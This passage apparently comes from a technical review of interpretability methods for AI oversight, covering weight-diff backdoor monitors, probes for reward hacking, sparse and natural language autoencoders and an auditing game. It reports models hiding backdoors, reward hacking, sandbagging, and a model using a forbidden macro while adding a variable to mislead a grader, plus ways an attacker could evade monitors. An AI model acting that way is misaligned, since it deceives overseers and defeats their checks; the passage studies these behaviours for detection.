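This direction promotes the tokens with the highest scores. SVD doesn't determine the sign, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so a researcher has to read both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. For example, if the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "fire", (−1, 0) for "ice" and (0, 1) for "tax", the direction (1, 0) gives them scores of 1, −1 and 0. Whether the matrix promotes "fire" or "ice" on a given prompt depends on the sign of $v_i \cdot x$.

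Millidge and Black introduced this method in 2022 and tried it on OpenAI's GPT-2 models, where one attention head had fire and ice at opposite ends of a direction. Using GPT-3 as the judge, they found a recognisable theme in about 70–80% of the 30 largest directions in the MLP matrices, and none in random matrices. Most of the readable directions were in later layers. Deleting the "fire" direction made the model less likely to write "fire" where the prompt called for it, but deleting one direction from one block rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

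Researchers still use the approach. *Beyond Components* finds separate computations in different singular directions of a single attention head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes replacing sparse autoencoders with the SVD of MLP weights, which needs no training.

### The output matrix as a dictionary

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies SVD to the unembedding matrix itself, which takes five lines of code. This matrix has a row for every token, so each of its singular directions already comes with a score per token. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens for the first 30 directions in three open models:

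| Model | Typical content of the leading directions | Unwanted vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Punctuation and common words, then groups such as software terms | None found |
| Gemma-2-2B | English in the spelling of books printed before the nineteenth century, and French | None found |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters, then mixtures of unrelated languages and topics | In several directions |

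Miyashita does not print the Qwen words because he considers them unfit for publication. They appear in both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. Miyashita concludes that post-training doesn't remove such vocabulary, and recommends the analysis as a standard check before release.

This goes further than the evidence supports. Readers haven't seen the words, so they can't judge them. The published code also reads only one end of each direction, so unwanted words could be at the other end in the two models that look clean. The same problem may also explain the paper's finding that post-training turned some of Qwen's bracket and punctuation directions into multilingual ones, because an arbitrary change of sign would look the same. Finding offensive words in an output matrix shows only that the model can write them.

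The paper's search for glitch tokens is more promising. These tokens rarely or never appeared in the model's training data and can make the model behave erratically. Miyashita gives each token $t$ the score $\sum_k \sigma_k |U_{tk}|$, which is low when the token's row lies mostly in weakly amplified directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, 9,819 tokens scored below the cut-off, including a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch and a cluster of lottery spam. The paper doesn't measure how many of the others cause erratic behavior.

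### What further training changed

A single matrix reflects everything a model has learned. To find out what one stage of training added, researchers can subtract the weights before that stage from the weights afterwards:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The top singular directions of this difference may show what the model learned in training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that training changes a matrix by a sum of terms $g h^{\top}$, where $h$ is a state the matrix received and $g$ is the error signal. Terms in the same direction add up, so a thousand of size 1 produce a singular value of 1,000, while a thousand unrelated ones have a total size of only about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, spread over many directions.

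A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It should leave a strong trace because every poisoned training example contains the trigger and pushes the model toward the same kind of change.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, build a monitor on this idea. In every layer, they take the top 20 output directions of the change in the attention output matrix and the top 20 of the change in the MLP output matrix. They run ordinary traffic through the model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags any input that produces a similarity outside the range for a direction, then widens that range to include it.

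This design limits false alarms. If all inputs come from the same ordinary traffic, the $n$th input has at most a $2/n$ chance of being the highest or lowest so far on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the rate is guaranteed to be below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when they see a trigger. They also tested models whose developers had tried to make them unlearn a topic, where the monitor had to flag questions about that topic. LoRA, in the first two rows below, is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them.

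| Models | Target requests flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoored with LoRA | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| One backdoored with LoRA, using several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| 45 backdoored by training all weights | 93–100% on average | 0.6% |
| Five backdoored through poisoned human feedback | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
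| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

On the five models with poisoned feedback, a black-box detector called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The monitor's result of 67% on one model was probably because some of that model's trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary traffic and widened the normal range. Detection was much better with different trigger words, but an attacker can choose common ones.

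The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three models and had GPT-5.1 describe the transcripts that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. When tested, Qwen used emoji in half of 50 replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

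However, finding no direction for a topic is only weak evidence that the topic was absent from the fine-tuning data. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of OLMo's directions had a political description. The method also can't describe a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger.

### Looking for a backdoor before anyone triggers it

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the singular directions of the weight change directly into words. They trained backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including one that mentions whales when triggered, and checked how high each lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". The J++ lens, the refined Jacobian lens described earlier, ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and placed it among the top ten tokens in 11 of them.

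These scores are for comparing methods, because they depend on knowing the right word in advance. An auditor would have to notice the odd one among 16 word lists per layer. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were traces of ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that compare outputs or activations did well on some backdoors but failed on those trained to leave no trace on normal text. Comparing weights also fails in some cases, and no method worked against every form of concealment the researchers tried.

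Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested the whole process of checking a weight change for a backdoor, including the verdict. A script summarises the weight change as one page of tokens, and a language model compares that page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made Gemma 3 270M write code that sends web requests to the wrong host.

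| Fine-tuned models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after briefly running the model |
|---|---|---|
| 47 backdoored by training all layers | 40 | 46 |
| 48 backdoored with LoRA | 0 | 41 |

The reviewer also flagged 7 of 320 clean models from their weights. At these rates, if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 28% of the flagged models would have one. The reviewer described the change accurately in all 40 correct detections. It flagged only 1 of the 47 when the description permitted the new host.

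The right-hand column is the more important result, and it comes from running the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, without the trigger, and listing the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. This test takes little compute, yet it did at least as well on full fine-tunes and far better on LoRA, so reading weights alone has not yet shown an advantage for this kind of backdoor. Reading only the top directions also misses most of the change. In three models Bulut examined during development, the top 16 held only 15–19% of the squared size of the change in a typical MLP output matrix.

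Other researchers look for a backdoor's trigger instead of the behaviour it causes. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures which tokens the changed matrices in early layers respond to most. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. The method works only after comparison with several clean fine-tunes, because most of the signal in the raw ranking comes from directions that the base model amplifies anyway. Even two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model produce rankings with a correlation of 0.78.

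*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) gives a similar warning about the shape of the spectrum. On one measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its size over directions, noise scored 0.336 and a real fine-tuning update scored 0.080. But the difference between an unrelated pair scored 0.077, so a concentrated spectrum alone does not show that anyone taught the model something specific.

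Khilar also shows that a trace can reveal a trigger even when the trigger works without the trace. When Khilar restored all the inspected weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knew the method could hide the trace without weakening the backdoor.

### Telling learned structure from noise

Random matrices have singular values too, so an auditor needs to know which ones chance could produce. The Marchenko–Pastur law answers this for a large matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns whose entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$. Nearly all of its singular values lie between

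$$s\,\lvert\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{n}\rvert \qquad \text{and} \qquad s\,(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})$$

In Llama 3 8B, the matrix $W_V$ for a whole attention layer is 4,096 by 1,024. If its entries were random with a standard deviation of 0.02, its singular values would run from 0.64 to 1.92. A singular value of 5 would almost certainly reflect something the model had learned.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, apply this test to 11 models. They estimate the noise from the median singular value and treat every singular value above the upper edge as signal. In Llama 2 7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values of $W_Q$ (37%) are classified as outliers.

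That share is suspiciously large, and the way they estimate the noise helps explain it. With the standard formula for the edge, their estimate puts the threshold for a square matrix at twice the median squared singular value. In a purely random square matrix, about 31% of the squared singular values exceed that threshold, and they make up about 72% of the total, compared with 88% for the outliers in Llama 2's $W_Q$. The trained matrices do have structure that chance can't explain, but less than the number of outliers suggests.

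### Removing parts of the spectrum

A stronger test is to delete some singular values and see what the model can still do. Dewage and colleagues did this to the attention matrices and measured accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MMLU, which tests broad knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25% on both.

| Model and deleted singular values | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
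| Mistral 7B, all 112,458 above the threshold | 81% → 26% | 63% → 27% |
| Llama 2 7B, 186,273 from below it | 76% → 71% | 46% → 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, 47,676 from below it, in $W_O$ only | 82% → 79% | 66% → 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, 7,013 from below it, in $W_V$ only | 82% → 65% | 66% → 25% |

The first row shows that the large values matter, which is unsurprising because the deletion removed about a third of all the singular values in those matrices and most of their squared size. In the more informative last row, deleting about a fifth of the values in $W_V$, all from the part that the threshold treats as noise, wiped out the model's performance on MMLU. Llama 3, unlike Llama 2 7B, shares each key and value head among several query heads, and Dewage and colleagues suggest that this spreads what $W_V$ has learned over many small singular values.

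The threshold is therefore a poor guide to what developers can safely remove when compressing a model. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from the spectra of BERT, Pythia and Llama 8B. These spectra depart from the random pattern among both the smallest and the largest singular values, and the corresponding directions overlap with those in which the models' activations vary.

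The damage from removing a weight matrix's top singular directions depends on the directions themselves, and not only on how much smaller the matrix becomes. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, removed the top 1% of singular directions from selected layers of four models. The models kept between 42% and 89% of their scores on five reasoning benchmarks. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, this did more damage than the average of five random controls with a matching spectrum, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

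Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, gave new GPT-2-style models starting weights that imitated the size and spectrum of trained models' weights but not their directions. After training, these models had a validation perplexity of 21.9 to 22.2, slightly worse than the 21.7 from a standard initialization. The experiment used a single random seed, but it gives no evidence that imitating the spectrum helps without the directions.

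### From a large singular value to a safety concern

A direction with a large singular value may not be important, an important direction may not mean anything, and a direction with a worrying meaning may not be a safety problem.

A direction with a large singular value adds little to the output if typical inputs have almost no component along it. An auditor therefore needs activations, or an ablation, to tell whether a direction matters.

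Important directions can also be unreadable, partly because of how SVD works. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two directions is equally valid. If a matrix writes "tax" along (1, 0) and "fire" along (0, 1) with equal strength, SVD may return (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which mix the two words. When the values are only close, a little noise can cause the same mixing. SVD also returns only perpendicular directions, so it can't match concepts whose directions aren't perpendicular to each other.

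The last step fails most often. A readable list of words shows which tokens a direction promotes, but not when the model uses it or for what purpose. Qwen's emoji directions predicted its behaviour well but had no bearing on safety. A direction that promotes words about weapons might help a model recognise and refuse dangerous requests. The best evidence of a threat would be a direction that stands out against clean fine-tunes, promotes words for something the developer didn't ask for, and changes the model's behaviour when removed. Bulut's reviewer covers the first two of these, but reaches its verdict without intervening on the model.

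### Spectral detectors that need a prompt

Researchers also apply spectral methods to what a model computes on particular texts. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, collect the states entering and leaving each layer on 2,000 passages, fit the matrix that best maps one to the other, and take its SVD. The fitted matrix reflects effects of attention and nonlinear functions that no single weight matrix shows. In GPT-2, Llama and a small DeepSeek model, the middle layers used fewer directions than the early and late ones. This analysis describes what layers do on average, but it doesn't explain in words what they do or judge a particular answer.

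*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) proposes a way to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It treats the tokens of a text as points in a network and uses the attention between each pair as the strength $w$ of their link. Noël then computes a matrix called the Laplacian from these links. Its second-smallest eigenvalue is zero if the tokens fall into separate groups with no attention between them, and tends to grow as the links between groups get stronger. For example, with only two tokens, the eigenvalues are 0 and $2w$.

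The detector flags a statement when this eigenvalue is unusually high in the last layer. It was right about 71 of 80 statements, compared with 60 for a method based on perplexity. Calling every statement true would have been right about 50. Noël tuned the threshold separately for each subject area, so the detector may do worse on new material.

The method is worst at detecting the errors that matter most, which are plausible factual errors. Contradictions such as "Five is smaller than three" strongly changed most of the spectral measures, but plausible factual errors scored almost the same as true statements on all the main ones. Factual errors also moved the eigenvalue in different directions in different models. They raised its average from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, where a detector that flags high values would miss them.

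## Probes, learned dictionaries and written explanations of activations

The lenses and spectra take little or no training, but their output is limited to vocabulary words and singular directions from the model's own matrices, which are poorly suited to showing whether an agent is cheating on its task. An overseer can instead train a separate tool on the activations. A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders train without labels, so they can find things nobody was looking for, but someone then has to check whether their output is true and whether it matters.

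### Probes

A linear probe turns an activation $h$, taken at a chosen layer and token, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a direction and $b$ sets the threshold. The usual way to find them is to collect activations with labels $y$ (1 for cheating, 0 for honest work) and minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

A simpler way is to subtract the average honest activation from the average cheating one and use the difference as $w$. Suppose the cheating states average (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 1). Then $w$ is (2, 0), and setting $b$ to −4 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. A new state of (3.5, 9) scores 95%, and (1, 9) scores 12%. The second entry doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

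Running a probe takes very little compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it adds 7,168 multiplications per token, while the model itself already uses 49 billion parameters. A developer can therefore run probes on every token of every conversation, which is hardly feasible with a second language model. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. Even at 2,000 tokens each, a second model would have to process almost a trillion tokens.

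Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors, published in September 2026, use the simpler method of taking the difference in average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The researchers then looked for passages of internet text whose activations lay far along the resulting direction. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on a speed test and not much else. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it needed in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage looks like the training examples, so the direction probably tracks something like gaming a measure.

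Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs when it tested three of the strongest open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. It reports that its probes catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses, and that they work well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be useful.

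The 50–96% figure also depends on a broad definition. It covers models that copy a memorised solution when told to solve the problem themselves, but also models that recognise an evaluation or reason about hidden tests, which an honest agent might do too. Goodfire suggests pausing a run when a probe fires, but at these rates that would stop most runs. It also suggests using the alarms to find broken environments and impossible tasks and repair them before training continues, which seems more practical.

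Developers also use probes in products. Google has put them into Gemini to catch misuse, and Anthropic uses one as a low-compute first check on conversations with Claude, passing whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. Both companies' probes look for known kinds of misuse, and developers can write as many examples of those as they like, but nobody has a supply of natural examples of a frontier model pursuing a hidden aim.

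If a developer uses a text monitor to label a probe's training examples, the probe may learn to reproduce the monitor's mistakes, in which case it adds little to the monitor except speed. Goodfire's artificial examples avoid this problem, but real cheating may look different inside the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

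$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\Big]$$

The training data consists of unlabeled activations from a large body of text. The output is a list of active features for each token. A person or another model then has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

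The penalty makes the features readable, but it also affects which features are learned. Suppose the model represents "recipe" along (1, 0) and "chocolate" along (0, 1), and a chocolate recipe produces the state (3, 4). With one feature for each idea, the activations are 3 and 4 and the penalty is $7\lambda$. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the same state with an activation of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favors a "chocolate recipe" feature if such recipes are common enough, even though the model represents the two ideas separately.

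SAEs raised great hopes in 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The paper extracted millions of features, including some related to deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code. This showed that SAEs could find safety-relevant concepts in a large model without anyone specifying them first. The paper did not establish whether having these features would help an overseer do a better job.

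Tests of SAE features in 2025 were mostly discouraging. When Google DeepMind's team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes restricted to a small set of SAE features, particularly on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training examples. One reason to expect this is that the features are computed from the activation, so by the data processing inequality they can't hold more information about the label than the activation does. The hope was that they would still help by making the relevant information easier to find from few examples, but what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct seems to have mattered more.

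These results are evidence against using SAEs to detect things we can already label. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs for exploration, where there is no label to train a probe on. But a later auditing test, described below, was discouraging for exploration too.

### Single neurons as ready-made detectors

If neurons are as readable as Goodfire and others now argue, an overseer may not need a learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models by building detectors for kinds of harmful text without labelled examples or training. For each detector, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks neurons whose most strongly activating passages, written descriptions and J-lens readings match the topic. The detector then monitors those neurons' activations.

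These detectors generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising, since a trained classifier can combine thousands of weak signals, while a handful of neurons covers only what their descriptions mention.

Descriptions based only on what activates a neuron can also miss its function. The "John" neuron adds that name in two unrelated contexts, but Shone and Dunlap point out that its existing automated description never mentions John. They therefore also consider what a neuron writes when making their selection.

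A high threshold probably also helps. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and that descriptions are most accurate there. In that range, activations simulated from the description alone could repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a detector that uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its response will contain harmful content. In the same study, the neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different patterns of activation. Knowing that a safety neuron is active is therefore not informative by itself, and a detector has to learn the pattern, which again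 requires labeled examples.

The gap in accuracy suggests using neurons and probes at different stages. When a new kind of misbehaviour appears and nobody has examples of it, a developer could use neurons to search traffic the same day, have people check the flagged cases, and train a probe on the confirmed ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise

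$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation from the description by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The idea is that if a description is good enough to rebuild the activation, it must contain much of the activation's information.

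The objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevent this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point.

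The researchers measure quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6–0.8. The reconstructions still miss 20–40% of the variance, and the score doesn't show whether this is noise or something an auditor would want to know.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides the best example of what NLAs are good for. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the NLA descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, long before the model wrote anything in Russian. Some of these descriptions came before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed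 "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect that in some training examples someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples. It is hard to see how a probe would have uncovered this, since researchers must choose what a probe detects before training it.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to it. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. In a similar case, the J-lens gave only loose words such as "hiding" and "secret".

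Told not to use macros in a task, Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a variable to the script stating that it had used none. Anyone who read the code could have found the macro, but only the NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The model's written output never mentioned this motive.

### When a fluent explanation is invented

NLA descriptions often get details wrong. For a prompt asking for a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

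The training objective helps explain why such errors persist. The reconstructor may still produce nearly the right activation from a description that names the wrong chronicle, because most of what the activation represents is Korean court history. Training then barely penalises the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

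An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but has no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the ones the auditor wants. If a description says "dogs" when the text is a baking recipe, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, calls it implausible but not false, because nobody can rule out that the model was computing something to do with dogs.

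The warm start adds another source of error. Its prompt asks Opus 4.5 to imagine a model's internal processing, and the researchers say that it "deliberately leads the witness". A verbalizer trained on the resulting summaries could have learned what an account of a model's thoughts usually sounds like. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may draw inferences from an activation that the target model never made, whereas a linear probe has much less capacity to do so.

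The descriptions' themes are more reliable than their details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers tested whether the two halves of the system had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

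Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured evaluation awareness as the share of transcripts in which at least one description, out of 50 for randomly chosen tokens in the response, mentioned being in a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 sets of prompts, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test shifted it as expected. The measure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations. It was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, where Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

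A transcript counts as aware if the description of any one of 50 tokens mentions a test, so even rare mistakes can inflate the measure. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts without test awareness would count as aware. The researchers took 4% as their approximate noise floor because 2 of 50 coding sessions were flagged, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% result is well above that range, but the evidence is weak for evaluations that scored only slightly above 5%.

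### The auditing game

The most demanding test of NLAs used the J-lens experiments' model organism that secretly caters to the supposed biases of reward models. An AI investigator running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use tools. To succeed, the investigator had to establish in its report that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits.

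Anthropic reports that the investigator won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. They had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. In earlier work, SAEs did help on this model when their training data included the invented documents that had taught the model about the biases. They may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents.

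The improvement is real, but the investigator with the NLA still missed the motive at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report several details that limit what the result means for a real audit:

- The NLA found the concept in a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located it. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and each additional layer means training another NLA.
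- The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric so that it gave credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had reasons for this, and checked the grader against their own judgement of 22 reports, but the change favours the method they were testing.
- Investigators who could search only the pretraining data often typed in "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and the NLA gave them no additional benefit. It did raise the win rate of investigators who could search all the training data, who mostly looked in the post-training part.

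NLAs take too much compute for most monitoring. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips (about 580 chip-hours). The trained verbalizer then generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Covering a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Some of the agent transcripts from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions of tokens. An investigator would first have to find the decisive moments by other means and use the NLA only there.

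### Whether internals beat transcripts

Access to internals sometimes beats reading and questioning a model, but not as a rule, and most of the evidence comes from models with planted flaws. The comparisons so far point in different directions:

| What the overseer was looking for | Better result from internals | Better result from text |
|---|---|---|
| The reward-model motive, without training data | NLA: 12–15%, against under 3% without it | |
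| Triggered requests to backdoored models (poisoned feedback) | Monitor built on weight changes: 99.8% on average, against 0.3–32% for a black-box detector | |
| Unspoken evaluation awareness | NLA above 5% on seven evaluations where the text showed none | The blackmail test, where the text showed more awareness than the NLA |
| A secret a model keeps | Activation oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three kinds | Starting the model's answer for it: over 90% on two kinds, ahead of lenses and SAEs |
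| One of 14 hidden behaviours | | Varied passages for the model to continue: 58.0%, the best of all the tools |

Internals helped most where the model had been trained not to disclose something and the investigator had no good question to ask. Where the investigator could trick the model into revealing something, text was usually as good and took far fewer resources. The result in the blackmail row is partly due to sampling, because the model wrote its suspicion in a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, which 50 random tokens easily miss. But even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of that suspicion, which is a reason not to treat a thought's absence from NLA descriptions as evidence that the model didn't have it.

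The row on evaluation awareness also needs a fairer comparison. Its text column counts only what the model happened to write, but an overseer could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility but prefer the NLA, because a model answering a question can draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. Both are good reasons, but we can't tell how much the NLA adds without results from asking the model. They also concede that a language model reading the full input would probably score well on all five tasks they used to track NLA quality during training, so those tasks compare one NLA with another but don't show that an NLA is needed.

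Goodfire claims that probes catch what chain-of-thought monitors miss. This claim is the most relevant to developers because it concerns ordinary agent work with no planted flaw. Developers need to know how many additional hacks a probe finds at the same number of false alarms.

The relative value of reading a model's text and examining its internals may also shift as models change. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that continues, internals will become relatively more useful even if interpretability does not improve, because monitoring text will be less effective. For now, an overseer with a limited budget should read the text first and examine internals where the text is suspicious or lacks the needed information.

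### Outside access and a different kind of training

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the interpretability company Goodfire, together with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Goodfire's inclusion shows that a leading developer thinks an interpretability company has something to contribute, but only the assessments themselves can provide evidence that its methods find problems other methods would miss.

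The main weakness of NLAs is that nobody can check most of their output. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is planning a tool that would avoid this problem. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an assistant on a very large number of experiments on the model under study. Each experiment is a short program that changes something by prompting, fine-tuning or steering, then measures the result. To look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), a program could give the model 20 coding tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, have a judge rate the answers from 0 to 10, and report whether the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher. The assistant learns to predict these results, and running the program always gives the right answer.

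If this works, the assistant would answer a question with an experiment that a person can run, whereas an NLA gives only a description. The plan assumes that any well-defined oversight question can be written as such a program. This is easy for the question of whether a model treats some users worse. It is much harder for the question of whether a model has an objective it wouldn't disclose, because someone first has to decide which measurements would count as having one. Steinhardt's article, published in July 2026, proposes the plan but has no results yet to compare with those of the other methods.

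Probes are the obvious choice for live monitoring wherever labels exist. NLAs and the J-lens suit an audit or the investigation of a few puzzling moments, with their results checked by a direct experiment or a method that needs less compute. None of these methods can establish that a flaw is absent.

| Method | Cost | Labels needed | Openness to surprises | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text and actions | A second model reads everything | None | High, for whatever the model writes | Good until models leave out what matters |
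| Logit lens | Almost none | None | Any concept with a single token | Often unreadable in early layers, and can be confidently wrong |
| Tuned lens | Short training for each layer | None | Mostly what the model is about to output | Predicts outputs well but skips intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | Low; a few passages can be enough | None | Single-token concepts the model could go on to express | Good on Claude models, mixed on smaller ones |
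| Spectral filters on activations | Low | None | Show that a signal is unusual, but not what it means | Clear causal effects, weak as a detector |
| Spectrum of weight changes | Low, but needs the earlier weights | None, though clean fine-tunes help | High; can work without the trigger | Varies widely with the type of fine-tuning |
| Linear probe | Almost none once trained | Yes | None | The best choice for behaviour that resembles its examples |
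| Single neurons | Low once descriptions exist | None | Moderate | Better than keyword search, usually worse than trained classifiers |
| Sparse autoencoder | High to train, moderate to run | None, but features need naming | High for common concepts | Worse than probes at known tasks; little help in the auditing game |
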